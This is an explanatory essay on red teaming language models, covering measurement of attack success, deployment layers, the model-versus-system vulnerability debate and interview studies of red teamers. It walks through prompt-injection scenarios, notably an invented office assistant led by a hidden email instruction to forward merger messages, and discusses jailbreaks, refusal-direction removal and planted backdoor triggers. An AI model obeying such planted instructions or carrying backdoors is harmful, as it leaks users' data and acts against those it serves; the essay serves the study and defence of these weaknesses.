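# Red Teaming Language Models: Practical Difficulties and How Vulnerabilities Depend on Context

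## What red teaming is and what a deployment adds to a model

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people, or programs working for them, try to make a system behave in ways it should not, so that its owners learn of failures before someone malicious finds them. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives. Red teamers can test either the model itself or a product built around it.

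Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, with teams that attacked classified systems to find their weak points, and the practice spread to other agencies after September 2001. Few people in AI knew the term when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and in October 2023 a US executive order officially defined the activity.

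### Open search and checking against a list

The order, quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), described red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It counted both harmful outputs and unforeseen behaviour as flaws, so it covered two activities with competing aims.

One kind of red teaming is an open search for failures that nobody has listed. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a post by the chipmaker NVIDIA that draws on interviews with practitioners, describes a manual craft of seeking a model's limits, in which practitioners tend to drop their theories about why the model behaves as it does and just try things. The other kind starts from a list of known harms. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which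 organisers tell testers what the model is not supposed to do, and the testers prompt it repeatedly until it does it. NVIDIA's own definition of content red teaming is also close to this second kind, because the test is whether outputs break a "pre-specified behavior contract". But the definition allows the contract to be implicit, which leaves room for much of the open search.

The choice between a list and an open search affects what a team can conclude. A list gives a count that the team can repeat next month, but it misses any failure that its writers did not imagine. An open search can find such failures but gives no rate, because the number found depends on the testers' skill and patience as much as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that research has been moving towards counting. The counts do not always rest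 on a clear idea of the harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, while 23 did not define harmfulness.

Practitioners and researchers also disagree about what red teaming covers. For some practitioners an "attack" implies malice, while for others, Singh and colleagues report, it means any stress test, including one for bias or factual error. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want red teams to imitate real adversaries, who will attack through ordinary software if that is easier than going through the model. Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope further by having the red team ask, before anyone builds anything, whether the problem needs AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that exercises differed in purpose, target,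 setting and the decisions they informed, and warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The loose usage does a lot of damage when a company announces only that it has red-teamed its model, but little when a team states which kind of exercise it ran.

### Why a good benchmark score proves little

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares benchmarks to software regression tests, which check that old bugs have not come back, and red teaming to the work of finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

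A model that passes all 500 prompts of a security benchmark may do so only because its developer patched the product against those prompts or trained the model on them, as NVIDIA points out. Even without such contamination, 500 passes put the failure rate below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (three divided by 500, a standard rule of thumb) only if attackers draw their requests at random from the same pool as the benchmark. But attackers read the refusal and reword the request, which they can do in endless ways, until something works.

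A bad score is much better evidence than a good one, because one real failure shows that the model can fail. But someone has to check that the failures are real. Wan and colleagues found that one automatic moderation tool flagged refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons. Red teaming has the same limit as a benchmark. It can prove that a weakness exists, CSET notes, but not that there are none.

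### The basic terms

Chouldechova and colleagues write a model's response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system under test, P is the prompt, and φ (phi) is the configuration. The configuration includes the operator's instructions, the sampling settings, the maximum answer length and whatever else governs the system. The same P can produce a different R when φ changes.

A judge J then looks at the response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of those verdicts over n prompts:

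ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

With one attempt per prompt, twenty successes on 500 prompts give a one-shot ASR of 4 per cent. A best-of-K rate counts a prompt as broken if any of K attempts works, so it is always at least as high as the one-shot rate. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model, and the choice affects the ASR. When Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two models, the ASR ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. Whether two such rates can be compared depends on whether they estimate the same quantity.

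A threat model states who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, what they want to achieve, and what counts as success. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files, since lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. Without a threat model, a tester can record a case of unwanted behaviour, called a finding, but can't establish that it is a vulnerability, which is a weakness that a stated attacker can use to cause a stated harm in a stated system.

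Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, divert it from the user's task, and the user is usually the victim. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this indirect prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly for any attacker's text that an application treats as instructions.

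### The layers of a deployed system

A model's deployment context is everything around the model when it is in use. Whoever sets up a test decides how much of that context a tester may see and change, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the level of access among the main design decisions. An outside tester may have only a customer's access, while a company's own team can often inspect every layer.

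The bottom layer is the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model itself. Customers of a closed commercial model never see them, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then retrain or edit them. Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on each of two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack added a computed string to the request and left the weights unchanged. The other removed the internal direction that the model's refusals depend on. The second attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending mostly on the judge. Sinha and colleagues note that once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot repair the downloaded copies.

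Sampling settings control how the software turns the model's calculations into text. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score z, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Answers hardly vary at a low temperature, but unlikely continuations become more common as it rises, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the next attempt. Developers who call the model from their own programs can often change these settings, while visitors to a chat website usually cannot. Verma and colleagues single out a setting that raises or lowers the chance of specific tokens, because an attacker can use it to recover the model's token probabilities.

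The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. An outsider normally cannot see or edit it but can try to get the model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate such a leak as minor if it exposes general guidance and serious if it exposes passwords or private data. An in-house team can rewrite the prompt and run the same attacks again, which is the most direct way to learn how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the prompt.

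Filters are separate programs, often classifiers, that block a message before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. To an outside tester, a blocked answer and a refusal by the model can look the same, so the tester may not know which one stopped the attempt. The tester can still vary the filter's input by changing a message's spelling, characters or language while keeping its meaning. CSET suggests testing versions with and without safeguards side by side, but only the owner of a closed product can arrange that.

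Users have the most control over the conversation history. The model processes the earlier turns again with each new message, so a request that fails as an opening message may succeed after a long, gradual buildup. NVIDIA describes testers who keep pushing when the model seems close to complying, and who back off or start a new chat when it seems about to refuse. Some products also keep memories between chats, and a sentence that an attacker plants there can remain after the conversation ends.

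Many products fetch documents from a database or the web and paste passages into the model's input, often without showing them to the user. A tester who can write to the source, by publishing a web page or filing a support ticket, can change that input without using the chat. Retrieval can also fail without any tampering. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a user may receive documents they had no right to see even when the underlying model is safe.

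A model with tools can act as well as write, and is called an agent. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as one that sends an email. The surrounding software carries out the request if the permissions allow it. An outsider may see only the effects, while an insider can read the log of calls, withdraw a permission and check what damage is still possible.

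Users and domain lie outside the software. Testers cannot change them, so organisers can only pick testers and scenarios that resemble them. Users and domain matter because the same output can help one reader and hurt another. Verma and colleagues give the example of creative invention, which is useful to a novelist but harmful in legal or medical advice. CSET notes that how much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill and on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

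### One model in three products

The following example is invented. Three organisations build on the same model, with the same weights.

| | Public chatbot | Insurer's customer assistant | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | General rules of conduct | Discuss policies and claims only; never promise a payment | Help one employee with correspondence |
| What it reads | The user's messages and pasted text | Policy documents, the customer's file, uploaded papers | Every email that arrives |
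| What it can do | Write text | Write text, look up a claim | Read, write and send email |
| Who can put text in front of it | The user, and authors of pages the user pastes | Customers, and firms whose papers they upload | Anyone who knows the address |

The model has one weakness: when a document contains an instruction, the model follows it about twice in a hundred times.

A user of the public chatbot pastes in a web page and asks for a summary. The page contains a hidden instruction to praise a certain product, and the model occasionally follows it. When it does, the user gets a bad summary that advertises the product. The attacker has to wait for somebody to paste in that page.

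At the insurer, a customer uploads a repair garage's invoice that contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to confirm that the policy covers the damage. If the assistant complies, its output is still only text, but it looks like a promise from the company because it appears on the insurer's own website. The customer may order the repair because of it.

The office assistant is at much greater risk. A stranger can send an email with a hidden instruction to forward recent messages about a merger to an outside address. The assistant reads all incoming mail and has permission to send, so the attack can succeed without anyone clicking on anything. Even if each such email has only a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. CSET's post describes a very similar case from a real exercise on a company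 assistant that could read and send email.

The office could require the employee's approval before any message is sent. The attack would then usually gain the attacker little, even though the model's weights had not changed. Sinha and colleagues state more generally that proper controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not, and that individually secure parts can combine into an insecure system. People disagree about whether the weakness then belongs to the model or to the product.

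The office assistant is not the riskiest deployment for every weakness. If a jailbreak gets the same model to give detailed help with making a weapon, the public chatbot is the main concern, because anyone in the world can use it anonymously. The office assistant answers one employee, whose employer can read the logs.

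## The argument that a vulnerability belongs to a system, not a model

The owner of the office assistant can make its weakness nearly harmless without changing the model, which suggests that the weakness belongs to the product. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general form of this claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay they published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in March 2024. They wrote mainly about misuse, where a user wants the model's help with something harmful.

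### Facts the model cannot see

The first premise is that whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it. For example, the sender of a phishing email may claim that a deadline is urgent and ask the reader to open a link. People send honest emails like that every day, and the phishing email differs only in that its link leads to a malicious page.

The second premise is that the model doesn't have access to those facts, and a malicious user can keep it that way. For example, he can ask the model only for the email and build the page himself.

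The third is that a model has to treat identical requests alike. If an honest marketer and a criminal send the same prompt P under the same configuration φ, the response R has the same probability distribution for both. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand such requests comes from a criminal. Answering all thousand would help the criminal, but refusing them all would also turn away 999 honest users.

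So a test of the model alone can't settle whether it is safe from misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think any model can be misused, and they would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, where attackers use the outputs. They still want red teaming as an early warning of what attackers can do with the newest models. They also want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that builds a powerful hacking tool out of its own model may learn something it can't fix and would rather not know.

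Their disinformation example works like the phishing one. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Their third example, biological weapons, is weaker. They argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. But each new release can change how much a model adds to what a search engine provides, or how much it helps with laboratory work.

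The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person consented.

The second premise looks weakest when one agent does the whole job. A user who has the same agent build the fake login page and write the email has shown it what it needed to know. The premise fails for an attacker this careless, but it still holds for one who splits the work between two accounts.

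In the phishing case, nobody has attacked the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) separates harms a system poses to others from weaknesses an outsider exploits in it, and phishing help belongs with the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to prompt injection, though less strongly, but they don't work out how. Doing so requires a definition of vulnerability that includes an attacker.

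### An attacker who controls part of the input

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as A with subscripts m and f, where m is the language model and f is the surrounding software. The software prepares the model's first input, carries out tool calls, builds each new input from the results, decides when to stop and passes on the answer. At step t, the model produces an output Oₜ = m(Cₜ), where the context Cₜ is everything the model reads at that step, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool descriptions.

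A vulnerability exists when an attacker with partial control over Cₜ can manipulate the model's output or change what the agent does next. The attacker inserts an attack a, which turns Cₜ into a poisoned context Cₜᵖ(a), and the exploit succeeds if

m(Cₜᵖ(a)) ≠ m(Cₜ)

When the office assistant reads the morning's mail, the attacker controls only one email in Cₜ. The assistant would normally output a summary for the employee, but the poisoned email causes it to output a tool call that forwards the merger messages.

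Read literally, the formula also counts changes that no attack caused. A legitimate email changes the summary too, and two runs can differ simply because the temperature is above zero. The definition also leaves out how likely the poisoned text is to get into Cₜ and what f does with the output. Bazinska and colleagues leave out the role of f deliberately, and acknowledge that in real agents the surrounding software contributes much to security by restricting what the model can do.

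They deal with the overcounting by adding an aim. Their "threat snapshot" records one moment in an agent's run, with the full context, the attacker's route and objective, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1. They built snapshots for ten invented applications, including a travel planner, a legal assistant and a company email tool. Each had three levels of defence: a system prompt with minimal security rules, a more elaborate prompt (with more harmless material in the context where relevant), and the minimal prompt plus a second call to the same model as judge.

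The team recruited 947 people to attack these applications in a game. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team kept the 210 that worked best across seven models and ran them five times each on 34 models, mostly from 2025.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was the most secure at every level of defence. The best and worst models roughly kept their places across these levels, but not across types of task, such as leaking hidden instructions or misusing a tool. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones, but most models were safer when allowed to reason before answering. The team also had a language model adapt the attacks to ten new applications, with similar routes of attack but different aims. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order.

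These results indicate that the outcome depends partly on the model, since a purely contextual weakness would have changed the order of the rankings. But the three defences are quite alike, as two are system prompts and the third is the same model used as a judge. None of them adds an outside filter, withdraws a permission or requires a human to approve an action, so the experiment provides little evidence about the changes that would matter most for the office assistant. The commercial models also came with whatever filters their providers run, so even m was partly a system.

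### Vulnerability within a subject domain

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, makes vulnerability depend on a context c, by which he mainly means the subject of the request, such as medicine or law:

V(f | c) = E [ sup P(y ∈ Y_bad | x′) ], with x drawn from D|c and x′ from B_ε(x)

Here f is the model, whereas Bazinska and colleagues use f for the surrounding software. D|c is the range of ordinary requests in that domain, and x is one of them. B_ε(x) contains every text within a distance ε of x, measured in changed tokens or by closeness in meaning, and x′ is one of those altered texts. Y_bad is the set of unwanted responses, y is the model's response, and P is the probability that y is in Y_bad. The sup takes the worst alteration for each request (strictly, the limit that the alterations approach), and E averages over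 requests.

Suppose the worst small rewording gives a 1 per cent chance of a bad answer for nine in ten insurance questions, and a 50 per cent chance for the rest. Then V is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. A red team that tries a few hundred rewordings may miss the worst one, so apart from sampling error, any error in its estimate of V will be an underestimate.

The formula omits the system prompt, the tools and the permissions, unless f stands for the whole system. It also uses the same Y_bad in every domain, although what counts as harmful varies by domain. It does not account for severity, which Maloyan handles in a separate risk term that multiplies the chance of success by the damage.

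The distance limit causes the most trouble for red teaming. Maloyan proves that, if the unaltered inputs cause no bad outputs, vulnerability to small alterations can't exceed the share of inputs whose outcome some small alteration can flip. But a prompt injection may add a paragraph of instructions, which puts it outside B_ε(x). For those attacks, Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to data.

### Four things that context can change

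Both definitions mainly concern whether the unwanted behaviour occurs. Context can also change whether an attacker can reach the behaviour, whether it does harm, and how much. Multiplying these four factors gives a rough estimate of expected damage. The table below uses invented figures for the weakness in the three products, where the model sometimes obeys an instruction hidden in a document.

| | Public chatbot | Insurer's assistant | Office assistant |
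|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents that reach the model each month | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the model obeys | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Share of those cases that do harm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per harmful case | $1 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected damage per month | $10 | $100 | $100,000 |

The chance that the model obeys is no longer 2 per cent in every product. The insurer's narrow instructions might halve it, and the office assistant's instruction to act on incoming mail might double it. These changes can't be worked out from the model's own score, so someone has to run the attack in each product.

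Reach depends on who can put text in front of the model, and an owner can sometimes restrict who can. The office could cut its figure from 50 to nearly zero by letting the assistant read mail only from known senders, though an attacker who took over a known sender's account would still get through.

The same behaviour may also do no harm. If the insurer's assistant obeys a hidden instruction to confirm cover, and the policy does cover the damage, the customer still gets a correct answer. Forwarding a merger message does no damage if it goes to a lawyer who already has it. A user of the chatbot who wanted advertising copy loses nothing when the summary praises the product.

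The damage depends on what happens after the model responds. If a model wrongly promises that an insurer will cover a car repair, the insurer has to pay for it, unless a clerk who checks claims before the garage starts work catches the mistake. A later check like this can't undo the damage if the model leaks a merger plan, because the plan can't be made secret again.

Testing the bare model provides evidence about only the second row, and only for one configuration. But that row multiplies all the others, so a developer who halves the model's tendency to obey hidden instructions may roughly halve the damage in all three products, which no single operator can do.

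### Weaknesses that travel with the weights

Some weaknesses are in the weights, so they are present in every system that uses the model, including all three products. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears. A model can also memorise private data and repeat it when asked the right question. The insurer would struggle to find either weakness because it has neither the weights nor the training data.

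Backdoors are hard to find even with full access to the model. Maloyan studied a small open model, Pythia-1.4B, using data from a 2023 competition to find planted triggers. He found substitute phrases that set off the hidden behaviour about 99 per cent of the time, but recovered only about 17 per cent of the true triggers, against 14 per cent for a baseline method. A product test without access to the model's internals would probably do worse. Weaknesses can also extend beyond one model's weights, since up to 62.6 per cent of Maloyan's attacks on one open model also worked on another.

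In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements for either side don't help.

A defender of the system view can accept all this and still argue that the weights determine only whether the behaviour is possible. An attacker who types a backdoor phrase into the public chatbot gets a strange answer on his own screen. If he sends the same phrase in an email to the office assistant, he may get the company's files. Similarly, a memorised medical record is a much more serious leak if the chatbot repeats it to a stranger than if the patient's own doctor reads it.

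That reply is good when the defender chooses the deployment and much weaker when the attacker does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a system prompt, filters or logging. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try every public chatbot and use the most permissive. Evaluators then need to know how the model behaves in the worst context available, and for downloaded weights that behavior depends almost entirely on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would still point out that an attacker needs a laboratory to build the weapon.

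The middle view is that model tests find possible vulnerabilities, which system tests then confirm or dismiss. Majumdar and colleagues take a similar view. They call the two levels complementary, with weaknesses found in the model informing the assessment of the whole system, and the system's risks determining what to test in the model. Information has to flow in both directions because passing a model test rules out few vulnerabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex ones. A team that tested its product only for weaknesses already seen in the model would miss those failures.

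### What each view predicts

If vulnerability belongs to the system, the same model should fail at very different rates in different deployments, and its score in isolation should predict those rates poorly. Model rankings should also change from product to product, and removing a permission or adding an approval step should prevent more damage than training the model further. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how a deployment's rules affect groups of agents, likewise holds that its test procedure carries over to a new deployment but its numerical results do not, so the owner should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules.

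If the weights matter most, rankings should stay largely the same across deployments. An attack found in one product should usually work in others built on the same model, and an update to the model should remove the failure from all of them.

The middle view predicts that weaknesses found in the bare model will turn up in products more often than chance, but that many will be unreachable or harmless there, and that system tests will find some failures the model tests missed. This view would be wrong if nearly every weakness found in the model held up in every product, since system tests would then add little, or if those weaknesses held up no more often than attacks picked at random, since there would then be little point in testing the model first.

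## What red teamers say in interviews

Checking these predictions requires testing whole deployments, including the instructions, permissions and users around the model. In three interview studies, many red teamers said they tested something narrower and explained why. The participants were volunteers describing their own work, not random samples, so their accounts can show that a problem exists and suggest what causes it, but not how common it is.

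### A pastime without a name

The earliest of these interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) approached the people who posted most often about breaking language models, then asked each of them to suggest others. The 28 participants included professors, employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

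The interviewees had no common name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others talked of alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" because the participants probed for limits by hand, built on one another's attacks and said they meant no harm. People who did mean harm would be unlikely to have told a researcher or posted their methods in public, so the study covers only the part of the practice that people disclose.

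Most participants attacked models in their free time, out of curiosity or for fun, and spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Formal red teams for language models barely existed. Members of one professional team began with methods from academic research, but started over for later systems and did what people on Twitter were doing.

An attack that worked one day might fail the next, because developers read the same public posts as the red teamers and closed holes from week to week. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. Without a record, a tester whose attack stops working can't easily tell whether the developer has fixed the model or the first success was luck. One participant described people who regenerated a reply a hundred times, got twelve toxic ones and concluded that the model was 12 per cent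 toxic. That figure applies only to the prompt they used, and a different prompt might have given 0 or 90 per cent.

Some participants judged harm by where an output ended up. One thought it hardly mattered if a chatbot was rude to someone who had provoked it in private, but he minded a great deal when people tricked a social media bot into insulting others. He also described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. After he explained prompt injection to the person who had shown him the site, that person tried it there and got pictures of people being beheaded.

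The specific techniques are now outdated, and many had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the final version of the study appeared. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid saying how many participants held a view, because they consider a practice real even if only one person follows it. This makes sense for a study mapping an unknown activity, but readers can't tell which habits were typical even among the 28 participants.

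### From craft to datasets

Researchers soon turned much of this craft into datasets, collections of prompts that anyone can run against a model. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who worked with such datasets. Twelve had made their own and ten had reused other people's. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release, which suggests the interviews took place in 2024.

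The researchers searched websites where people share datasets and code, found 107 suitable candidates and invited 76, starting with those whose work others downloaded and cited most. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. The search also left out work on security exploits, so the study provides little evidence about attacks like the poisoned email to the office assistant.

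Twenty participants saw red teaming as a search for prompts that break a model. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so they looked for efficient search methods and judged each method by its attack success rate and how varied its successful attacks were. The other two saw red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradictory replies. They started with labelled examples and measured their results against the labels.

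Neither approach requires anyone to decide which product the model will be part of or who will use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most participants had a generic population in mind and did not specify whom a given output would harm. Professional taste may partly explain this. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore disliked papers about rewording prompts because he thought they contributed little technically, and he would probably think the same of a study of what an insurer's customers might ask.

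Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single messages, although some participants pointed out that a longer conversation can get past a refusal. The three who had studied conversations were the two participants who thought in terms of detection and one of the 20 searchers. This count may be slightly off, since another searcher mentioned that his team had a paper on conversational attacks. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns of English. A single-message score can therefore make a public chatbot look safer than it is, because its users can continue the conversation.

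None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although some had done so on other projects. The postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said, for example, that if a model explains how to make poison gas, only a professional can judge whether the explanation is accurate. But people who publish datasets for other researchers may need a doctor or a lawyer less than a company that sells medical or legal software does. Even if the 22 participants had been a random sample, the lack of such collaborations among them would be compatible with up to about 13 per cent of the field having one.

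### Where the definitions of harm come from

A researcher who reuses a dataset usually adopts its definition of harm. Two participants drew harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 500 prompts that many jailbreak papers use, and another took questions from BeaverTails, which sorts harm into 14 categories. Some had found few alternatives at the time. Others wanted results comparable with earlier papers, which is a good reason, but it means that what a dataset's creators chose to include can shape years of later work.

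Filters' definitions of harm also shape the datasets they are used to build. A doctoral student in the US used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts from existing conversations, then kept only those whose replies the safety classifier Llama Guard marked as harmful. The dataset therefore excluded anything that either tool missed, even if it could do serious damage.

Participants also ranked harms when they chose what to sample. One concentrated on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about a celebrity. A research scientist in Israel, whose team was building a dataset about stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A model could do well on that dataset and still insult people in countries with different stigmas.

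Few participants challenged the definitions they had inherited. A doctoral student in Germany did, removing 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. He may well have been right, but his attack success rate covers a different set of prompts from other HarmBench results, and readers can allow for that only if he reports the change.

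Reused datasets can also be less varied than they look. BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, but one participant found that most of the entries reworded the same few, so a model with a good score has been tested on fewer distinct actions than the length of the list suggests.

Making a dataset from scratch doesn't remove the problem. A participant in Spain set 22 categories of risk before testing began, so the testing could miss risks outside those categories. Another participant, in South Korea, collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then sorted them into six kinds, but a different researcher might have sorted them differently.

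The scientist in Israel said that his choice of data depended on the application, and gave an insurance company as an example. The insurer's assistant in the earlier example could make a costly mistake by wrongly promising to pay for a repair. Testing with a general list of illegal or offensive requests would probably not reveal this, because the customer's question is innocent and the answer is polite.

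### Findings that are hard to call

Participants often could not decide whether an attack had worked. Some attacks succeeded on one model and failed on another, or succeeded once and then failed on the same model. Reporting only the successful run makes an attack look more reliable than it is, and a tester who stops after one failure may miss the weakness, so results have to include the number of runs.

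In other replies, the model declined in its opening sentence and then answered the request anyway. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would record such a reply as safe, even though the attacker got the forbidden content.

An undergraduate in India said jailbreaks are often less harmful than they seem, because a model asked how to build a bomb may give wrong or fictional instructions. Such a reply shows that the attack got past the model's training, which is useful to a developer for improving that training, but it doesn't show that the attacker can now build a bomb. A red team that counts these replies together with accurate instructions in one success rate mixes two quantities, and a threat model would have specified which one to measure.

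What testers judged harmful, and why, could also depend on law and language. A foreign doctoral student working in South Korea could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the laws there differed from those in the student's home country. Two participants were unsure whether a model had broken copyright law by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another had seen a model respond differently in English and Chinese when asked whether long phone use damages eyesight. In English it mockingly told the user that blindness was inevitable, and in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Both answers are bad, but the fault a tester reported would depend on which one they read. Anecdotes like this can't establish how often language changes a model's behaviour; that requires controlled experiments.

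Careful reading would settle some of these cases, but there are often too many to read. A doctoral student in the US had helped run competitions in which people tried to break models. One competition produced more than two million chats, and hiring people to read them all was not feasible. At half a minute per chat, one person would need about eight working years.

Most participants used another language model or a classifier to judge results, though they did not fully trust these judges. The undergraduate in India used three because each made different mistakes, and found that one could give the same prompt different scores at different times. Another participant warned that researchers adopt automatic judges without first checking that they suit the task. Eight of the 22 participants had people check at least some results, but most had no particular criteria for choosing those people.

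Academic testers also depend on the companies whose models they study. OpenAI banned one participant's laboratory from its API because the laboratory's red teaming had produced harmful content, which violated the terms of use. The ban probably made sense as a rule against misuse, since a red teamer's requests look just like an attacker's from the outside, but it also let OpenAI stop an external test of its own product.

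### Three obstacles inside organisations

A company's own red team does not have to worry about such a ban, but its managers can restrict what it tests and ignore what it finds. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, recruited through social networks and referrals. Most worked for companies, some as contractors, and the rest included university researchers and an outside expert on crisis management. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. The researchers used the first two interviews mainly to refine their questions, so the study's counts are generally out of 15.

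Ren and colleagues name three obstacles: resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia. Resistance means an organisation refuses to make the change a finding requires, largely because red teaming happens late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described tests just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed launch date.

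Two red teamers said they were pressured to go easy even though they were outside contractors. The clearest example came from one who tested weather-forecasting software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied the AI system and generated false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the invented disasters might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media. Then they grew angry and ordered the team to stop, because they wanted the blue team (the engineers defending the system) to win. The red team disabled the features its attacks relied on, but the defenders could not fix the flaw because it was in the system's architecture. The other contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the blue team should win.

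Mediocracy means that an organisation fixes only what it must to stay out of trouble with regulators. The crisis-management expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four testers each monitored part of a similar list, and they discussed nothing else in their meetings. Such tests would pass a bot that misleads or humiliates someone without using a listed word. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be only the second worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

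Inertia means that a red team finds little because of how the organisation has set up its work. A university researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues have already built defences. The crisis-management expert had a manager who told testers to use their imagination and avoid documented attacks, because the engineers would have fixed those already. That reasoning holds only if the fixes worked and no later update has undone them. Repeating old attacks takes little effort, so a team that skips them saves little and may miss a vulnerability that any outsider could find with a web search.

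These obstacles make a report that finds no problems hard to interpret. The product may be sound, or the team may have relied on a list of forbidden words while a manager pressed them to launch. The keyword lists are probably based largely on Chinese content rules, so companies elsewhere may have different minimum standards. Pressure to launch seems less likely to be specific to China, though 17 interviews in one country can't confirm that.

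One account was more encouraging. When a user who was helping to test an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, staff at the company that made it arranged for a human counsellor to follow up. The test led to help for that user, which a score could not have done.

### Why harm to vulnerable users surfaced late

Ren and colleagues argue that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, mainly because testers had little contact with such users beforehand. Few participants used research about users to decide what to look for. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said people who easily believe others, another said teenagers, and a third said only her company's customers.

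Some companies brought users into their tests, but mainly as attackers. One contractor's firm recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. These users could represent someone who wants to break the product, but they were poor substitutes for a lonely teenager who wants to talk to it.

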